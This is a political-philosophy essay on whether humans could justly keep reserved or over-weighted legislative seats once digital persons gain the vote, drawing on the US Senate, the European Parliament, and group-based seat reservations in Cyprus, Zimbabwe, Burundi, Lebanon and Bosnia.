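The Senate and the European Parliament give some people extra weight because of where they live, whereas seats reserved for humans would give people extra weight for being human. In *The US Senate*, Robin (2013) describes asking students of constitutional law to imagine a Senate with two seats for each racial or ethnic group in the census instead of two for each state. Almost all of them call the idea undemocratic. When he points out that a vote in Wyoming already counts for far more than one in New York, they reply that small states need protection.

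The students may have a better reason than the one they give. Three tests help to separate a territorial unit from a group:

- **Movement:** can people move from one unit to another?
- **Range of opinion:** does each unit contain people from every side of politics?
- **Bloc voting:** do a unit's members vote together against everyone else?

People who can move between territorial units are not stuck with a weak vote for life. Extra seats for a unit also favor one side less when its residents hold a full range of opinions. Bloc voting needs a separate test because people who disagree about taxes and schools may still vote together when their group's status is at stake.

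### How Wyoming and Malta fare

Any American citizen can move to Wyoming and vote there. In 2024 Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris in the state by about 123,000 votes, so 0.3% of California's population could have reversed the result by moving there, if all of them had voted for Harris. Hardly anyone moves for a stronger vote, since jobs and family matter more. But the extra voting weight belongs to the state, so people gain or lose it when they move. Each move from California to Wyoming also narrows the gap in voting weight between the two states.

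Similarly, EU citizens can settle in another member country and vote there in European elections, so a German who moves to Malta has nearly nine times the voting weight they had in Germany.

Wyoming and Malta both contain a range of opinion, but Malta's seats reflect it better. About a quarter of Wyoming's voters chose Harris, but the whole state elects both senators, so both can easily come from the majority party. Trump, who won Wyoming, also received about six million votes in California, roughly ten times Wyoming's entire population. In 2024, Malta's voters elected three Labour and three Nationalist members to the European Parliament, where the two parties sit in rival political groups.

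Wyoming is a weaker example of bloc voting. A 2013 New York Times article that Robin quotes noted that Alaska, Wyoming and the two Dakotas had voted Republican in every presidential election since 1968. This alliance is durable, but party holds it together, and it has usually included Texas, the second most populous state.

### Do small states share an interest?

Delegates to the Constitutional Convention of 1787 argued over whether the large states would combine against the small ones. In the debates of 28 and 29 June, published in *Records of the Federal Convention* (University of Chicago Press), James Madison argued that Virginia, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania had little in common. They were far apart, and their main products were tobacco, fish and flour respectively. The records of Congress showed no sign of the three voting together. Madison thought powerful neighbours were more likely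 to become rivals than allies, as Rome and Carthage had.

On 30 June, according to the notes in Teaching American History's *CC Day 32*, Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut suggested that the large states might combine to secure free ports for Boston, Philadelphia and the Chesapeake if a trade treaty allowed only three or four. This was a real possibility, but it depended on where the harbours were, so a populous inland state would have gained nothing from it.

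Luther Martin of Maryland argued that the small states should have equal votes whether or not their interests differed from those of the large states. Equal votes could not harm the large states if all the states wanted the same things, and unequal votes would endanger the small states if they didn't. A defender of extra seats for humans could borrow this argument, since humans would need those seats only if their interests differed from those of digital persons. But in that case humans could also use the seats against digital persons, so Martin's argument shows only that the allocation matters to both sides.

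Alexander Hamilton called the dispute over representation "a contest for power, not for liberty". He asked whether the people of Delaware would be any less free if each of them had the same vote as a Pennsylvanian. Humans might have better grounds than Delaware did for answering yes, if a digital majority could threaten their basic income.

Madison thought the real conflict was between North and South, over slavery. He held back his plan to give each region the advantage in one chamber because he did not want to inflame a conflict that was apt to arise by itself, and because the chambers' unequal powers would upset the balance. A chamber designed around humans and digital persons would have both problems. It would write their division into the constitution, and humans would be safe only if their chamber had enough power.

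Madison meant this as an argument against equal votes for states, but the historian Jack Rakove, whom Robin quotes, argues that talk of regional security led even some delegates from large states to see merit in them. Slaveholders later used the Senate to protect their regional interests. For most of the years between 1819 and 1850, Congress kept the numbers of slave and free states equal or nearly so, which gave the slave states about half the Senate although they had well under half the country's free people. Representation by territory can therefore serve a permanent bloc if its members happen to be concentrated in enough of the territorial units.

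In *More on the Unprincipled Nature of the Senate*, the legal scholar Richard Primus argues that small states have never been an interest group. He imagines a Senate with two members for each letter of the alphabet, elected by the people whose surnames begin with it. Voters named Quinn or Xu could defend themselves better than under equal representation, but nobody would think this justified the system, because people with rare initials have no common cause to defend. They would share only a wish to keep their extra power, which any unequal rule creates in the people it benefits.

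Primus then considers what would happen if a hundred districts of equal population elected the Senate. Rural voters would lose influence in large and small states alike, but some small states might prefer the resulting policies, since Hawaii, Rhode Island, Nevada and Utah are more urban than the country as a whole. Large states are also divided by party. When Primus wrote in 2018, the ten largest were about to have ten Republican and ten Democratic senators. He accepts that some reasons could justify unequal representation in some legislatures, but finds none that applies to the small states.

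The extra weight of small states in the Senate is less dangerous than it looks. The people of Wyoming and Vermont can't use their combined seats to exploit everyone else, because they rarely agree on how to use them. A Californian who loses a Senate vote loses to a coalition whose views many other Californians share, and the next vote may produce a different coalition.

For the same reason, small states have less need of extra weight. They don't need additional seats to prevent oppression if nobody is trying to oppress them as small states. Buchanan, in *The End of the Two-Senators-per-State Rule*, says that their residents are not a "discrete and insular minority", a phrase American lawyers use for a group that prejudice shuts out of ordinary politics. State legislatures have had to apportion seats by population since *Reynolds v. Sims*, and he sees no evidence that big cities have ignored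 the rest of their states since then. He relies on his own impression of a few states rather than a systematic study, but the disaster that opponents of the ruling predicted is at least hard to find.

### Chambers that reserved seats for a group

Several countries have over-represented a group of people rather than a territory. In the table, relative weight compares the named group with everyone else. The population shares for Zimbabwe, Burundi and Lebanon are rough estimates.

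| Chamber | Group | Share of people | Share of seats | Relative weight | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyprus, House of Representatives | Turkish Cypriots | 18% | 30% | 2.0 | 1960-1963 in practice |
| Zimbabwe, House of Assembly | Whites | 3% | 20% | 8 | 1980-1987 |
| Burundi, National Assembly | Tutsi | 14% | 40% | 4 | Since 2005 |
| Lebanon, parliament | Christians | 33% | 50% | 2 | Since 1990 |
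| Bosnia and Herzegovina, House of Peoples | Croats | 15.4% | 33.3% | 2.7 | Since the 1995 peace agreement |

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, its population was about 80% Greek Cypriot and 18% Turkish Cypriot, according to UNFICYP, the United Nations force there. The negotiators designed the new state around that division. Article 62 of the constitution, reprinted in *Constitution of Cyprus* by Mexico's Electoral Tribunal, gave Greek Cypriots 70% of the seats in the legislature and Turkish Cypriots 30%, and had each community elect its own members. Country Studies' *1960 Constitution* explains that Turkish Cypriots also had three of the ten ministers and a vice president who could veto some laws.

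Turkish Cypriots held 15 of the 50 seats in Cyprus's House of Representatives, too few to block an ordinary law. But taxes, municipal laws and changes to the electoral law needed a majority of each community's members, so eight Turkish Cypriots could defeat a tax that all 35 Greek Cypriots supported. According to the House's *Historical review*, the Turkish Cypriot members voted down the tax bills in 1961, and the country had no income tax law for four years. The review blames the constitution for letting a small minority overturn the majority's will. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution* blames the Greek Cypriots for objecting to the power-sharing they had agreed to. It also reports Turkish complaints that the government had not given Turkish Cypriots their promised 30% of public service jobs.

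Fighting broke out between Greek and Turkish Cypriots in December 1963. The Turkish Cypriot members left the House of Representatives, in what its official history describes as a withdrawal and Turkish Cypriots have long called an expulsion. Their seats have been empty ever since. In 1985 the remaining members enlarged the House to 80 seats and set aside 24 for Turkish Cypriots, which kept their share at 30%. The constitution required two thirds of each community's members to approve such a change, but no Turkish Cypriot members were present, so the House relied on a doctrine of necessity to proceed without their consent. If humans had a veto over changes to their seats, those seats could likewise be changed without their consent if they left the chamber or were driven out.

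Cyprus also made it hard to change groups. Article 2 of its 1960 constitution (ICL, *Cyprus > Constitution*) assigned people to a community by origin and language, by cultural tradition or by religion. Anyone who wanted to switch needed approval from the other community's elected chamber. A married woman belonged to her husband's community, whatever she wanted.

At the Lancaster House talks in London in 1979, negotiators agreed to reserve 20 of the 100 seats in Zimbabwe's lower house for whites, who were about 3% of the population. Asians and people of mixed race voted on the same roll. The seats were meant to reassure the white minority, which had ruled the country as Rhodesia, and to persuade its leaders to accept majority rule. For seven years, only a unanimous vote of the house could remove the seats. After that, 70 votes would be enough.

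The party of Ian Smith, the former Rhodesian prime minister, won all 20 white seats in 1980 and 15 in 1985. Robert Mugabe, who led the new government, took the 1985 result as a sign that many whites had not accepted the new order. Parliament abolished the seats in 1987, soon after the seven years were up. By then emigration had greatly reduced the white population, but it still had 20 seats, so its relative weight had at least doubled.

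The reserved seats helped end a war and gave whites time to adjust or leave. They also gave Smith's party a platform that depended on white votes alone, so its candidates had little reason to seek black voters' support.

Burundi's 2005 constitution requires a National Assembly that is 60% Hutu and 40% Tutsi, with three additional members from the much smaller Twa group. Hutu and Tutsi have equal numbers in the Senate, which gives each Tutsi about six times the weight of each Hutu. The quotas came from the Arusha peace agreement of 2000, which aimed to end a civil war that killed about 300,000 people. Tutsi officers had dominated the state for decades, and many Tutsi feared what a Hutu majority might do to them in power.

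Tutsi don't elect their members separately, as Zimbabwe's whites did. Parties put up mixed lists, and if the results miss the quotas, officials add members to meet them. A Tutsi member may therefore belong to a mostly Hutu party and have been elected mainly by Hutu voters. This has weakened ethnic blocs in parliament, but it also means a Tutsi quota doesn't guarantee members whom most Tutsi would have chosen.

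Burundi's ethnic quotas still applied at the 2025 election, but they now give Tutsi less protection. Under the 2005 constitution, laws needed two thirds of the votes in the Assembly, so Tutsi members, with 40% of the seats, could block them by voting together. The 2018 constitution kept the Tutsi share of seats but lowered the threshold for ordinary laws to a majority, which ended that veto. It also required the Senate to review within five years whether the quotas should continue.

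From independence in 1943, Lebanon's parliament had six Christians for every five Muslims, a ratio loosely based on a 1932 census that had found a small Christian majority. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped end a fifteen-year civil war, changed this to equal numbers. Parliament now has 64 Christian members and 64 Muslim and Druze members. This equal split is meant to last only until parliament adopts an electoral law without religious quotas, which it has not done in more than thirty years.

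Christians are now probably about a third of Lebanese citizens, but nobody knows exactly because the country has not held another census, and a new count would reopen the argument over seats. People of all religions in a district vote for all of its seats, and Christian politicians have often complained that Muslim voters choose some of the Christian members.

That complaint would be far more serious for humans. If humans were 1% of the electorate and everyone voted for every seat, digital persons would decide which humans sat in the human seats. Humans would have to elect their members separately, as Turkish Cypriots and white Zimbabweans did, but separate elections are the system most likely to produce blocs.

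### Bosnia and the people who belong to no group

The peace agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 set up a second chamber, the House of Peoples, with five Bosniacs, five Croats and five Serbs. Bosniacs were 50% of the population in the 2013 census, Serbs 30.8% and Croats 15.4%, so a Croat has more than three times a Bosniac's representation. The remaining 3.7%, classed as "Others" in the constitution, have no seats. They include Jews, Roma and people who decline to name an ethnic group.

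Every law needs the chamber's consent. If three of a people's five delegates declare that a proposal threatens their people's vital interest, it then needs a majority among the delegates of each people. After the 2022 election, the five Bosniac delegates came from four parties and the five Serbs from three, so opinion varied somewhat within each group. But Bosnian politicians still organise by community, and no party had delegates in more than one group.

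In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), Bosnian citizens Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged the rule that only Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs could stand for the House of Peoples or the three-member presidency. Bosnians classify their own ethnicity, so both men could have qualified by declaring that they belonged to one of the three groups, but neither wished to.

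The judges accepted that the rule had served a legitimate purpose when it began. The ceasefire was fragile, and peace required the consent of the three peoples who had been fighting. This could explain the absence of other groups from the talks "without necessarily justifying" it. By 2009, however, the former enemies had merged their armies and Bosnia had amended its constitution for the first time. Other forms of power-sharing were possible without shutting anyone out completely, and Bosnia had promised to bring its electoral law into line with European standards. The Court found unlawful discrimination in the rules for both the House of Peoples, by 14 votes to three, and the presidency, by 16 to one.

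The judges objected to the total exclusion of everyone outside the three groups, not to reserved seats in general. They said that Bosnia need not abandon power-sharing altogether and that states may treat groups differently to correct inequalities between them. They did not rule on whether 15% of the people should have a third of the seats.

A chamber with only human and digital seats might also exclude some people. A person whose brain had been scanned and run as software might feel human but be legally digital. Someone whose mind ran partly on neurons and partly on hardware might fit neither category. Sejdić and Finci's case suggests that the constitution would need a place for such people. It also suggests that an emergency that justified reserving seats for humans at the start might not justify it fourteen years later.

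### The Kovačević case

Slaven Kovačević, a political scientist from Sarajevo, challenged the same Bosnian rules as a voter, whereas Sejdić and Finci had complained that they could not stand for office. He could not vote for the candidates who best represented his views, he argued, because he lived in one half of the country and the rules limited each half's delegates by ethnicity. Strasbourg Observers (2025), a legal blog, describes this as a shift from the passive right to stand to the active right to vote. In August 2023 a smaller panel of the Court agreed with him by six votes to one.

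In *Case of Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights rejected Kovačević's application on two grounds on 25 June 2025, without deciding whether the country's electoral system was fair to voters.

The first was his conduct. He had made unsupported accusations against the Court's then president and misled the judges about information on his ethnicity that had been published on a council website. The judges found by 16 votes to one that this was an abuse of the right to apply, according to Verfassungsblog (2025).

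The other was that he had not shown that he was a victim of discrimination. When the judges asked whom he was comparing himself with, he named voters in Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of the country, but they could not vote in his half either. The majority thought he wanted to redesign the constitution and had not shown any harm to himself in particular. The European Court of Human Rights' own summary, *Publication of the complete text of the judgment concerning Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), presents the same point as central to the ruling.

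Much of the majority's reasoning treats the rules as territorial. The judges observed that most European countries divide voters into constituencies and that many second chambers represent regions or other special interests. Judge Faris Vehabović, dissenting, replied that the House of Peoples "represents only ethnic groups". He had a point, since nearly a fifth of the people in Republika Srpska were not Serbs in 2013, yet all five of its delegates must be Serbs. The rule is partly territorial, but a Bosniac who moves there still cannot become one of those delegates.

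Four other judges thought the Court should have stopped once it had found an abuse of process, so the ruling is a weak precedent on group representation. It left the 2009 judgment standing. The Grand Chamber repeated that the rules on who may stand for election are discriminatory and regretted that Bosnia had not changed them after more than fifteen years. That delay may matter more than either ruling to anyone relying on courts to end an outdated privilege.

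### Humans as a class

Humans would do badly on the movement test because a digital person has no known way of becoming human. Humans might one day be able to become digital persons by having themselves run as software, but they would lose 99% of their representation under a rule that gave each human 99 times a digital person's weight.

Letting people classify themselves, as Bosnia does, would probably make membership in the human group too open. If humans were 1% of the electorate, just over 1% of digital persons could match their vote in the human seats by registering as human. Human seats would need a legal test of who is human and an official to apply it, and Cyprus shows how intrusive such tests can become.

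Humans would represent a wider range of opinion than Wyoming or Malta does, since every existing party and ideology is a human one. How often they would vote together is harder to predict. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected about 30% of citizens to favour civil rights for digital minds ten years after the first digital mind is created. If humans held 360 of 720 seats and 30% of their members sided with a united digital half, the digital side would win by 468 votes to 252. However, members who support civil rights for digital minds could still oppose them on other issues, and humans would probably vote together if a bill threatened their income or food.

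Humans could try to avoid the problem by keeping the weight territorial. Existing states would keep their two senators, and digital persons would vote wherever their hardware was. This would pass the movement test, but digital persons could move so easily that the weight would protect nobody. The 26 smallest American states, which elect a majority of the Senate, have 59.6 million residents. About 60 million digital persons, distributed among data centres in those states, could outnumber the humans in every one of them. Free movement helps make Wyoming's weight tolerable among humans, who move slowly and at some cost, but it would work very differently among people who could move as files.

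The strongest argument for comparing humans to a small state is that political disagreements might not divide humans from digital persons. Some members of both groups might want higher taxes, stricter laws on copying or more spending on science, and they might form parties together. The extra human seats would then shift the balance between mixed coalitions, much as Wyoming's Senate seats do, and would pose little threat to digital persons.

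The best argument for comparing humans to a constitutionally privileged group is that humans would have extra representation by birth, and no digital person could acquire it. The humans in power before digital persons could vote would probably also have written the rule. White Rhodesians were in a similar position in 1979. The comparison does not necessarily condemn humans, because they might also resemble the Tutsi or the Turkish Cypriots, privileged groups that had reason to fear for their safety.

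Seats reserved by group membership are a better comparison than seats allotted by territory, because humans would need protection if digital persons voted together against them, and politics would then be divided between the two groups. Without that division, the human seats would be as harmless as Wyoming's Senate seats and about as hard to justify. A defender of human seats can't claim both that digital persons would vote as a hostile bloc and that humans never would. The closest precedents are therefore Cyprus, Zimbabwe, Burundi, Lebanon and Bosnia. The largest relative weight that any of them adopted was about 8, in Zimbabwe, which ended it after seven years.

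## The founding bargain as a justification

Several of the chambers that reserve seats for a group came out of peace talks. Burundi's quotas and Zimbabwe's white seats each helped to end a war that one side might otherwise have gone on fighting. The US Senate also exists because some states refused to join a legislature based only on population. Yoo (2021), in *The Proper Role of the Senate*, calls the compromise between large and small states "the price of having the Constitution". If everyone agreed to an unequal chamber in return for something they all wanted, perhaps their successors should keep to the agreement.

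The argument has three premises:

1. Some of the parties would have stayed out if every person's vote had counted equally.
2. Everyone did better in a union with unequal votes than they would have done apart.
3. Terms that the founders fairly agreed also bind people who come later.

This argument does not depend on small states sharing an interest or facing any danger, so it survives Primus's objection that they have never been an interest group. It also sets no limit on relative weight, because if the parties promised each other half the seats, they are bound by that promise however their populations change.

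### The American and European bargains

The first premise is plausible for both unions. Small states threatened to walk out in 1787, and no country has to join the EU or accept a treaty it dislikes.

On the second, the law professor Michael Dorf argues that if a federal system is worth having, the Senate may be a necessary part of it, as Take Care's *Federalism and the Senate* reports. Primus answers that the states would keep all their own powers if Senate seats followed population. Both could be right, since equal votes may have been necessary to form the union without being necessary to keep it. The argument then depends on whether people are still bound by a concession once they have the union it was made to secure.

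That third premise is weak in the American case. Of the 26 least populous states, which together could control the Senate, only Delaware, Rhode Island, New Hampshire and Connecticut were among the original thirteen. Congress admitted the other 22 later, on the same terms as the old states. California accepted those terms in 1850, when it was one of the least populous states and stood to gain from the rule that now puts it at a large disadvantage.

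The European bargain is much more recent than the American one. Every current member agreed to the Lisbon Treaty, which sets the present limits on seats, either by ratifying it or, in Croatia's case, by joining after it took effect in 2009. A member that regrets the terms can also leave, as Britain did, a right that American states do not have.

### An offer humans could make

Humans would start from a stronger bargaining position than Delaware had in 1787. They would hold every seat until they gave digital minds the vote, so they could offer it on condition that humans keep half the seats in one chamber. The first digital persons would gain political rights, and control of the other chamber as their numbers grew. Humans would gain protection against being outvoted, and both groups would avoid a struggle over enfranchisement. Digital persons created later would inherit the agreement, as Californians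 inherited the equal representation of states in the Senate.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise of this kind over resources. They imagine "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources, and compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. To someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as the first, because digital minds could make the world many orders of magnitude richer. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times today's total wealth.

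In their later propositions, Bostrom and Shulman also think a plausible, though weaker, case could be made for leaving existing humanity with a significant fraction, such as 10%. That is a thousand times the smaller share, so there is a wide range to bargain over.

The total amount of political power does not grow with wealth. A chamber of 720 seats stays that size however rich the country becomes, and 0.01% of it is less than a tenth of one seat. Digital persons would therefore give up far more by granting humans half the chamber than by granting them a small share of resources. The best reason to include seats in the deal is that they would help humans enforce it. Humans with 0.01% of the wealth and no seats would depend on the goodwill of a majority that could vote to take that wealth away.

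Shulman and Bostrom find their compromise attractive before any digital persons exist, but they ask whether carrying it out afterwards would be permissible. Reserving a share for humans deprives nobody at first, but later there may be a trillion digital persons who could use it. Shulman and Bostrom's usual test, whether people would accept the same rule among non-digital minds, helps here.

A country short of workers might offer citizenship to immigrants on the condition that existing families and their descendants keep half the seats in parliament. The first immigrants might gladly accept, but their great-grandchildren, born in the country and still under-represented, would have a serious complaint. Shulman and Bostrom offer a more favorable comparison with minorities whom societies support at some expense, including disabled people and the British royal family. This comparison supports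 reserving resources for humans better than it supports reserving seats for them, since Britain funds its royal family only after having taken away nearly all of its power.

### Putting a price on the vote

Delaware was entitled to stay out of the union, but humans may not be entitled to withhold the vote from digital persons. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that artificial persons would have a claim to the vote, humans would be demanding extra representation in exchange for something they already owed. An official who demands a bribe for a passport makes the same kind of offer. The applicant may accept and be better off for it, but the official has no right to the money.

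A defender could argue that humans set the terms of the bargain before digital persons exist. On some moral views, we have duties only to existing people, so humans would have no duty to create digital persons and might do so only on terms that protect humans. But nobody has a duty to have children either, and parents still cannot make a child's birth conditional on the child giving up the vote. The freedom not to create someone may justify conditions that keep creation safe for existing people, but not every condition that benefits them.

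Another defence appeals to bargaining power. Some contractarian theories derive fair terms from what self-interested parties would agree to, so humans who were much stronger than digital minds could claim a correspondingly large share. Shulman and Bostrom think weighting interests by bargaining power comes perilously close to "might makes right". This defence would also protect humans poorly in the long term, because digital persons could demand new terms as soon as they became the stronger party.

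Digital persons might not need a union with humans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recall Rawls's account, in which cooperation is necessary because people have roughly similar powers, can all be harmed by others, and live with moderate scarcity. Persons who run on electricity and can multiply at will might not depend on humans in this way, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city. They leave open whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitution or live as two peoples. Humans would have most to offer early on, while digital persons still relied on human-owned power stations and data centres, but that is also when the fewest digital persons would exist to agree to a union.

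### Persons created after the agreement

If 10,000 digital persons approved the terms and the digital population then grew to a billion, only one in 100,000 would have consented. No American alive today consented to the Senate either, but people born after the 1787 agreement took more than a decade to outnumber those alive when it was made. A digital population might reach that point within weeks.

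Copies may be a special case. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances of one AI might share rights and responsibilities, much as a person remains responsible for what they did when they were younger. If so, an exact copy of a digital person who accepted the terms might also be bound by them. The same reasoning would not bind a newly designed mind, or a human child whose parents accepted the terms.

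Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans could keep the compromise stable by creating a large majority of contented digital minds, designed to want to preserve it and to pass that wish on to the minds they design in turn. They compare this with genetically engineering children to hold particular values, which many people would find more troubling than teaching children those values. But they see two differences. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural starting point for them to disturb. A digital mind might also be free of the conflict that an engineered child might feel between implanted wishes and others.

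These differences help to show that the design need not harm the mind, but they do not make its consent evidence that the terms are fair. When someone accepts an offer they could have refused, that is some sign that it serves them. But a designer could make a mind content with half the seats, a tenth of them or none, so its contentment does not show which share is fair. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect AI systems if someone has engineered it. Building a billion voters who favour human seats would also be the same tactic as building a million who favour one candidate, which is the abuse that made equal votes a problem.

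Every constitution binds people who never agreed to it, as a defender of the founding bargain can point out. But people born under a constitution have reason to obey it because it treats them tolerably well and lets them change it, and neither reason depends on what the founders promised one another. Buchanan asks why an "unprincipled compromise" from the eighteenth century should be sacrosanct in a country that professes one person, one vote.

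A better reply appeals to trust. Humans would give up their monopoly on power first, and they could hardly take the vote back from a digital majority. If that majority then abolished the human seats, no group would have much reason to give up power in exchange for a promise again. Digital persons might need such promises themselves. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to replace older digital minds quickly with newer ones, so members of a digital majority could soon become an outdated minority, hoping that newcomers would respect old agreements.

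Breaking an agreement loses less trust if the agreement was unjust. The American founding bargain also protected slavery. As Orts points out, the country ignored the clause on returning fugitive slaves after the amendments that followed the Civil War, and many states ratified one of those amendments only because Union generals forced them to. Americans did not conclude that their constitution's other promises were worthless. A digital majority that thought humans had extorted their seats could likewise abolish those seats and still expect others to trust its promises.

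### Review dates and limits on weight

The agreement could limit how long its protections last. Besides protecting equal state votes in the Senate, Article V shielded two clauses from amendment only until 1808, as Baker and Dinkin note, and Zimbabwe's reserved white seats had firm protection for seven years. A review date would let later digital persons reconsider terms they had never accepted and give humans time to find other safeguards.

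Choosing the date would be difficult because digital minds might run thousands of times faster than human brains. For a mind running a thousand times faster, seven years would feel like 7,000. It might make more sense to hold a review each time the digital population grew tenfold.

The agreement would also need a rule for who decides at the review whether the human seats continue. If a digital majority could end them on its own, humans would have only a temporary promise. If humans had to consent, they could keep the seats for ever. The agreement could avoid both problems by fixing a timetable at the start, under which humans would hold half the chamber for a set period, then a third, then a small guaranteed number.

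A limit on relative weight would deal with changes in population more directly. Dorf on Law's *How Much of a Problem is the Senate?* (2018) mainly objects that the gap between the largest and smallest states is too wide to justify exactly equal representation, and that Article V makes it practically impossible to give small states a smaller advantage. An agreement to over-represent humans could avoid both problems by capping a human's weight at, for example, 100 times a digital person's. Humans would then keep half the seats until they fell to one person in 101. The cap would reassure digital persons, but humans would lose most of their protection just as they became very scarce.

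A founding bargain would be easier to justify if the parties did not know whom its terms would favour. A post on the legal blog Balkinization (2022) discusses constitutional rules that people write now for later use, before they can tell who will benefit. California was in roughly that position in 1850, but humans and digital persons would not be, because everyone would expect humans to become the minority. A rule protecting any group whose share of the population fell below a certain level would be more impartial, but it would also have to cover small groups of digital persons.

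### Keeping terms from necessity or from conviction

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls distinguishes two reasons for keeping to an agreement. Under a *modus vivendi*, each side complies because breaking the terms would harm its own interests, and it would pursue its aims against the other side if it became strong enough. His example is religious toleration in sixteenth-century Europe. Catholics and Protestants both thought that rulers should uphold the true faith, so they tolerated each other only while neither could win. The second reason is that each side thinks the agreement is right in itself. Such an agreement is more secure because each side would keep to it even if it became the stronger one.

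The Senate began as a *modus vivendi*. The small states argued for the rule that suited them, and Madison wanted seats based on population, partly on principle and partly to maximise Virginia's power, according to a column in Jewish World Review. The balance of power has since changed completely. Orts notes that California alone would have the world's fifth-largest economy, and a California negotiating today would hardly agree to the same number of senators as Wyoming. Yet the rule has lasted, and according to Balkinization, Americans from lawyers to fourth graders take it for granted. They may approve of it, or they may never have thought it could change.

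A *modus vivendi* between humans and digital persons would break down just when humans came to need it, because power would have passed to digital persons. Humans would need digital persons to believe that the extra seats were justified, and for that digital persons would want some reason besides the promise, such as a conviction that vulnerable minorities deserve protection. That reason would then justify the seats more than the agreement did. The agreement would still be useful for settling details. Fairness rarely determines whether a minority should have a third of the seats or half, and people who accept that it should have extra seats can reasonably hold each other to the figure they chose.

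### Orts's statute and the value of entrenchment

The protection of states' equal votes in the Senate was a late addition to the bargain. On 15 September 1787, two days before the delegates signed the Constitution, Roger Sherman warned that three quarters of the states might one day abolish a state or take away its equal vote. His first proposal would also have protected each state's control of its internal affairs. Madison objected that every state would then demand a guarantee of its own, and the proposal failed by eight states to three. Gouverneur Morris then offered a version limited to votes in the Senate, which the delegates accepted without debate (Natelson, *Prohibition on Amendment*, Heritage Foundation, 2025).

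Humans would have good reason to ask for something similar, because the next legislature could repeal an ordinary law. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) quotes an 1853 Supreme Court ruling that no legislature can "disarm their successors" of powers the people have given them.

Orts thinks this kind of protection holds Americans to a bargain they can no longer defend. He starts from John Locke's complaint in 1690 that a ruined town with little left but a shepherd and some sheep could send as many members to Parliament as a populous county. Locke wanted the executive to correct such cases. Orts wants Congress to do it, through a Senate Reform Act that would give each state one senator for each hundredth of the national population living there, with a minimum of one. On 2017 figures, California would have 12 senators and Texas nine, 26 states would lose one of their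 two, and the chamber would grow to 110. Wyoming now has 68 times as many senators per resident as California, and the act would reduce that to 5.7 times. The widest gap, between Wyoming and Louisiana, would be about 8 to 1.

He has four answers to the objection that Article V forbids this:

- Article V restricts amendments, and his reform is a statute.
- "Equal suffrage" now refers to the equal votes of citizens, because since 1913 the voters of each state, not its legislature, have chosen its senators.
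- The states already gave their consent when they ratified amendments that let Congress protect voting rights.
- A state is its people, and emancipation and the later extensions of the vote changed who those people are.

*Stop Trying To Make Reapportioning The Senate Happen* (2019), published in the conservative magazine The Federalist, replies that a statute cannot do what even an amendment cannot. If Congress could set aside the rule of two senators per state, it could also set aside the rule that House seats follow population. The Seventeenth Amendment, which introduced the popular election of senators in 1913, repeats that each state has two, and it came well after the Fourteenth, on which Orts relies. *Hyper-democracy rears its head*, a commentary in the local newspaper The Citizen, adds that Orts's plan would make a mockery of the reliability of a written constitution.

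Orts's critics have the better legal argument. Even Froomkin and Froomkin, who want urgent reform, call the clause a genuine bar in *Saving Democracy from the Senate*. Orts's fourth answer also fits badly with a 1922 case that Natelson describes. Opponents of women's suffrage argued that adding so many voters without Maryland's consent would destroy the state's autonomy as a political body, but the Supreme Court disagreed. The electorate had roughly doubled, but Maryland was still the same state with the same obligations.

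Humans should still take Orts's argument as a warning. If their constitution also promised every person an equal vote, a digital majority could cite that promise as grounds for disregarding the human seats. It might instead redefine "human" to include software copies of human brains. Froomkin and Froomkin list other ways around the Senate's protection that leave the states equal, including removing the chamber's powers, abolishing it, and adding senators elected by the whole nation. If a chamber had 50 human and 50 digital seats, adding 50 seats elected by everyone would cut the guaranteed human share to a third, even though the two groups would still have equal numbers of guaranteed seats.

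Technology might close these gaps. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two parties who distrust each other could build one together, but the less capable party might miss a hidden flaw. It would be safer for the less capable party to design the bot and the other to inspect it, provided the less capable party could build one good enough. In negotiations with advanced digital minds, humans would probably be the less capable party.

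Perfect enforcement would make the bargain harder to defend to the digital persons it bound. If they could never change the terms, their failure to do so would not be a sign of acceptance. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, particularly choices that might remove the will to reverse them, and designing digital persons to consent would remove that will. The EU's arrangement is easier to defend because a country that cannot change the rules can still leave. If digital persons could also leave, with enough hardware and energy to live on, those who stayed would have a weaker complaint about the human seats. But humans would then have no seats in the legislatures of those who left.

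## Minority protection, equality of peoples and stakes as justifications

Even if no old agreement required digital persons to give humans extra seats, they might have moral reasons to do so. Without those seats, humans might lose every vote that was vital to them. Humans might also be a distinct people, entitled to a voice as a people as well as one for each member. Or some decisions might put more at risk for humans than for anyone else. These reasons do not depend on a promise, so they would also apply to digital persons created long after the founding.

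### Voters who always lose

Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine a place with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters. In one referendum after another, every white voter supports white supremacy and every black voter opposes it. The black voters are a persistent minority, and they have a complaint even though each has an equal vote.

The argument for extra seats assumes that equal votes matter because they let people defend their interests. A group that loses every vote on its vital interests can't defend them, so it should have more than its numerical share of power. Humans would be in this position if they made up 1% of the electorate and digital persons voted together to cut the basic income below what a human needs.

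How much power the group should have depends on the wrong that power is meant to correct. Abizadeh (2021) argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that each member of a persistent minority has less power than each member of the majority, because having others who reliably vote the same way is a kind of power. Unequal arrangements such as federalism can therefore make a democracy more equal.

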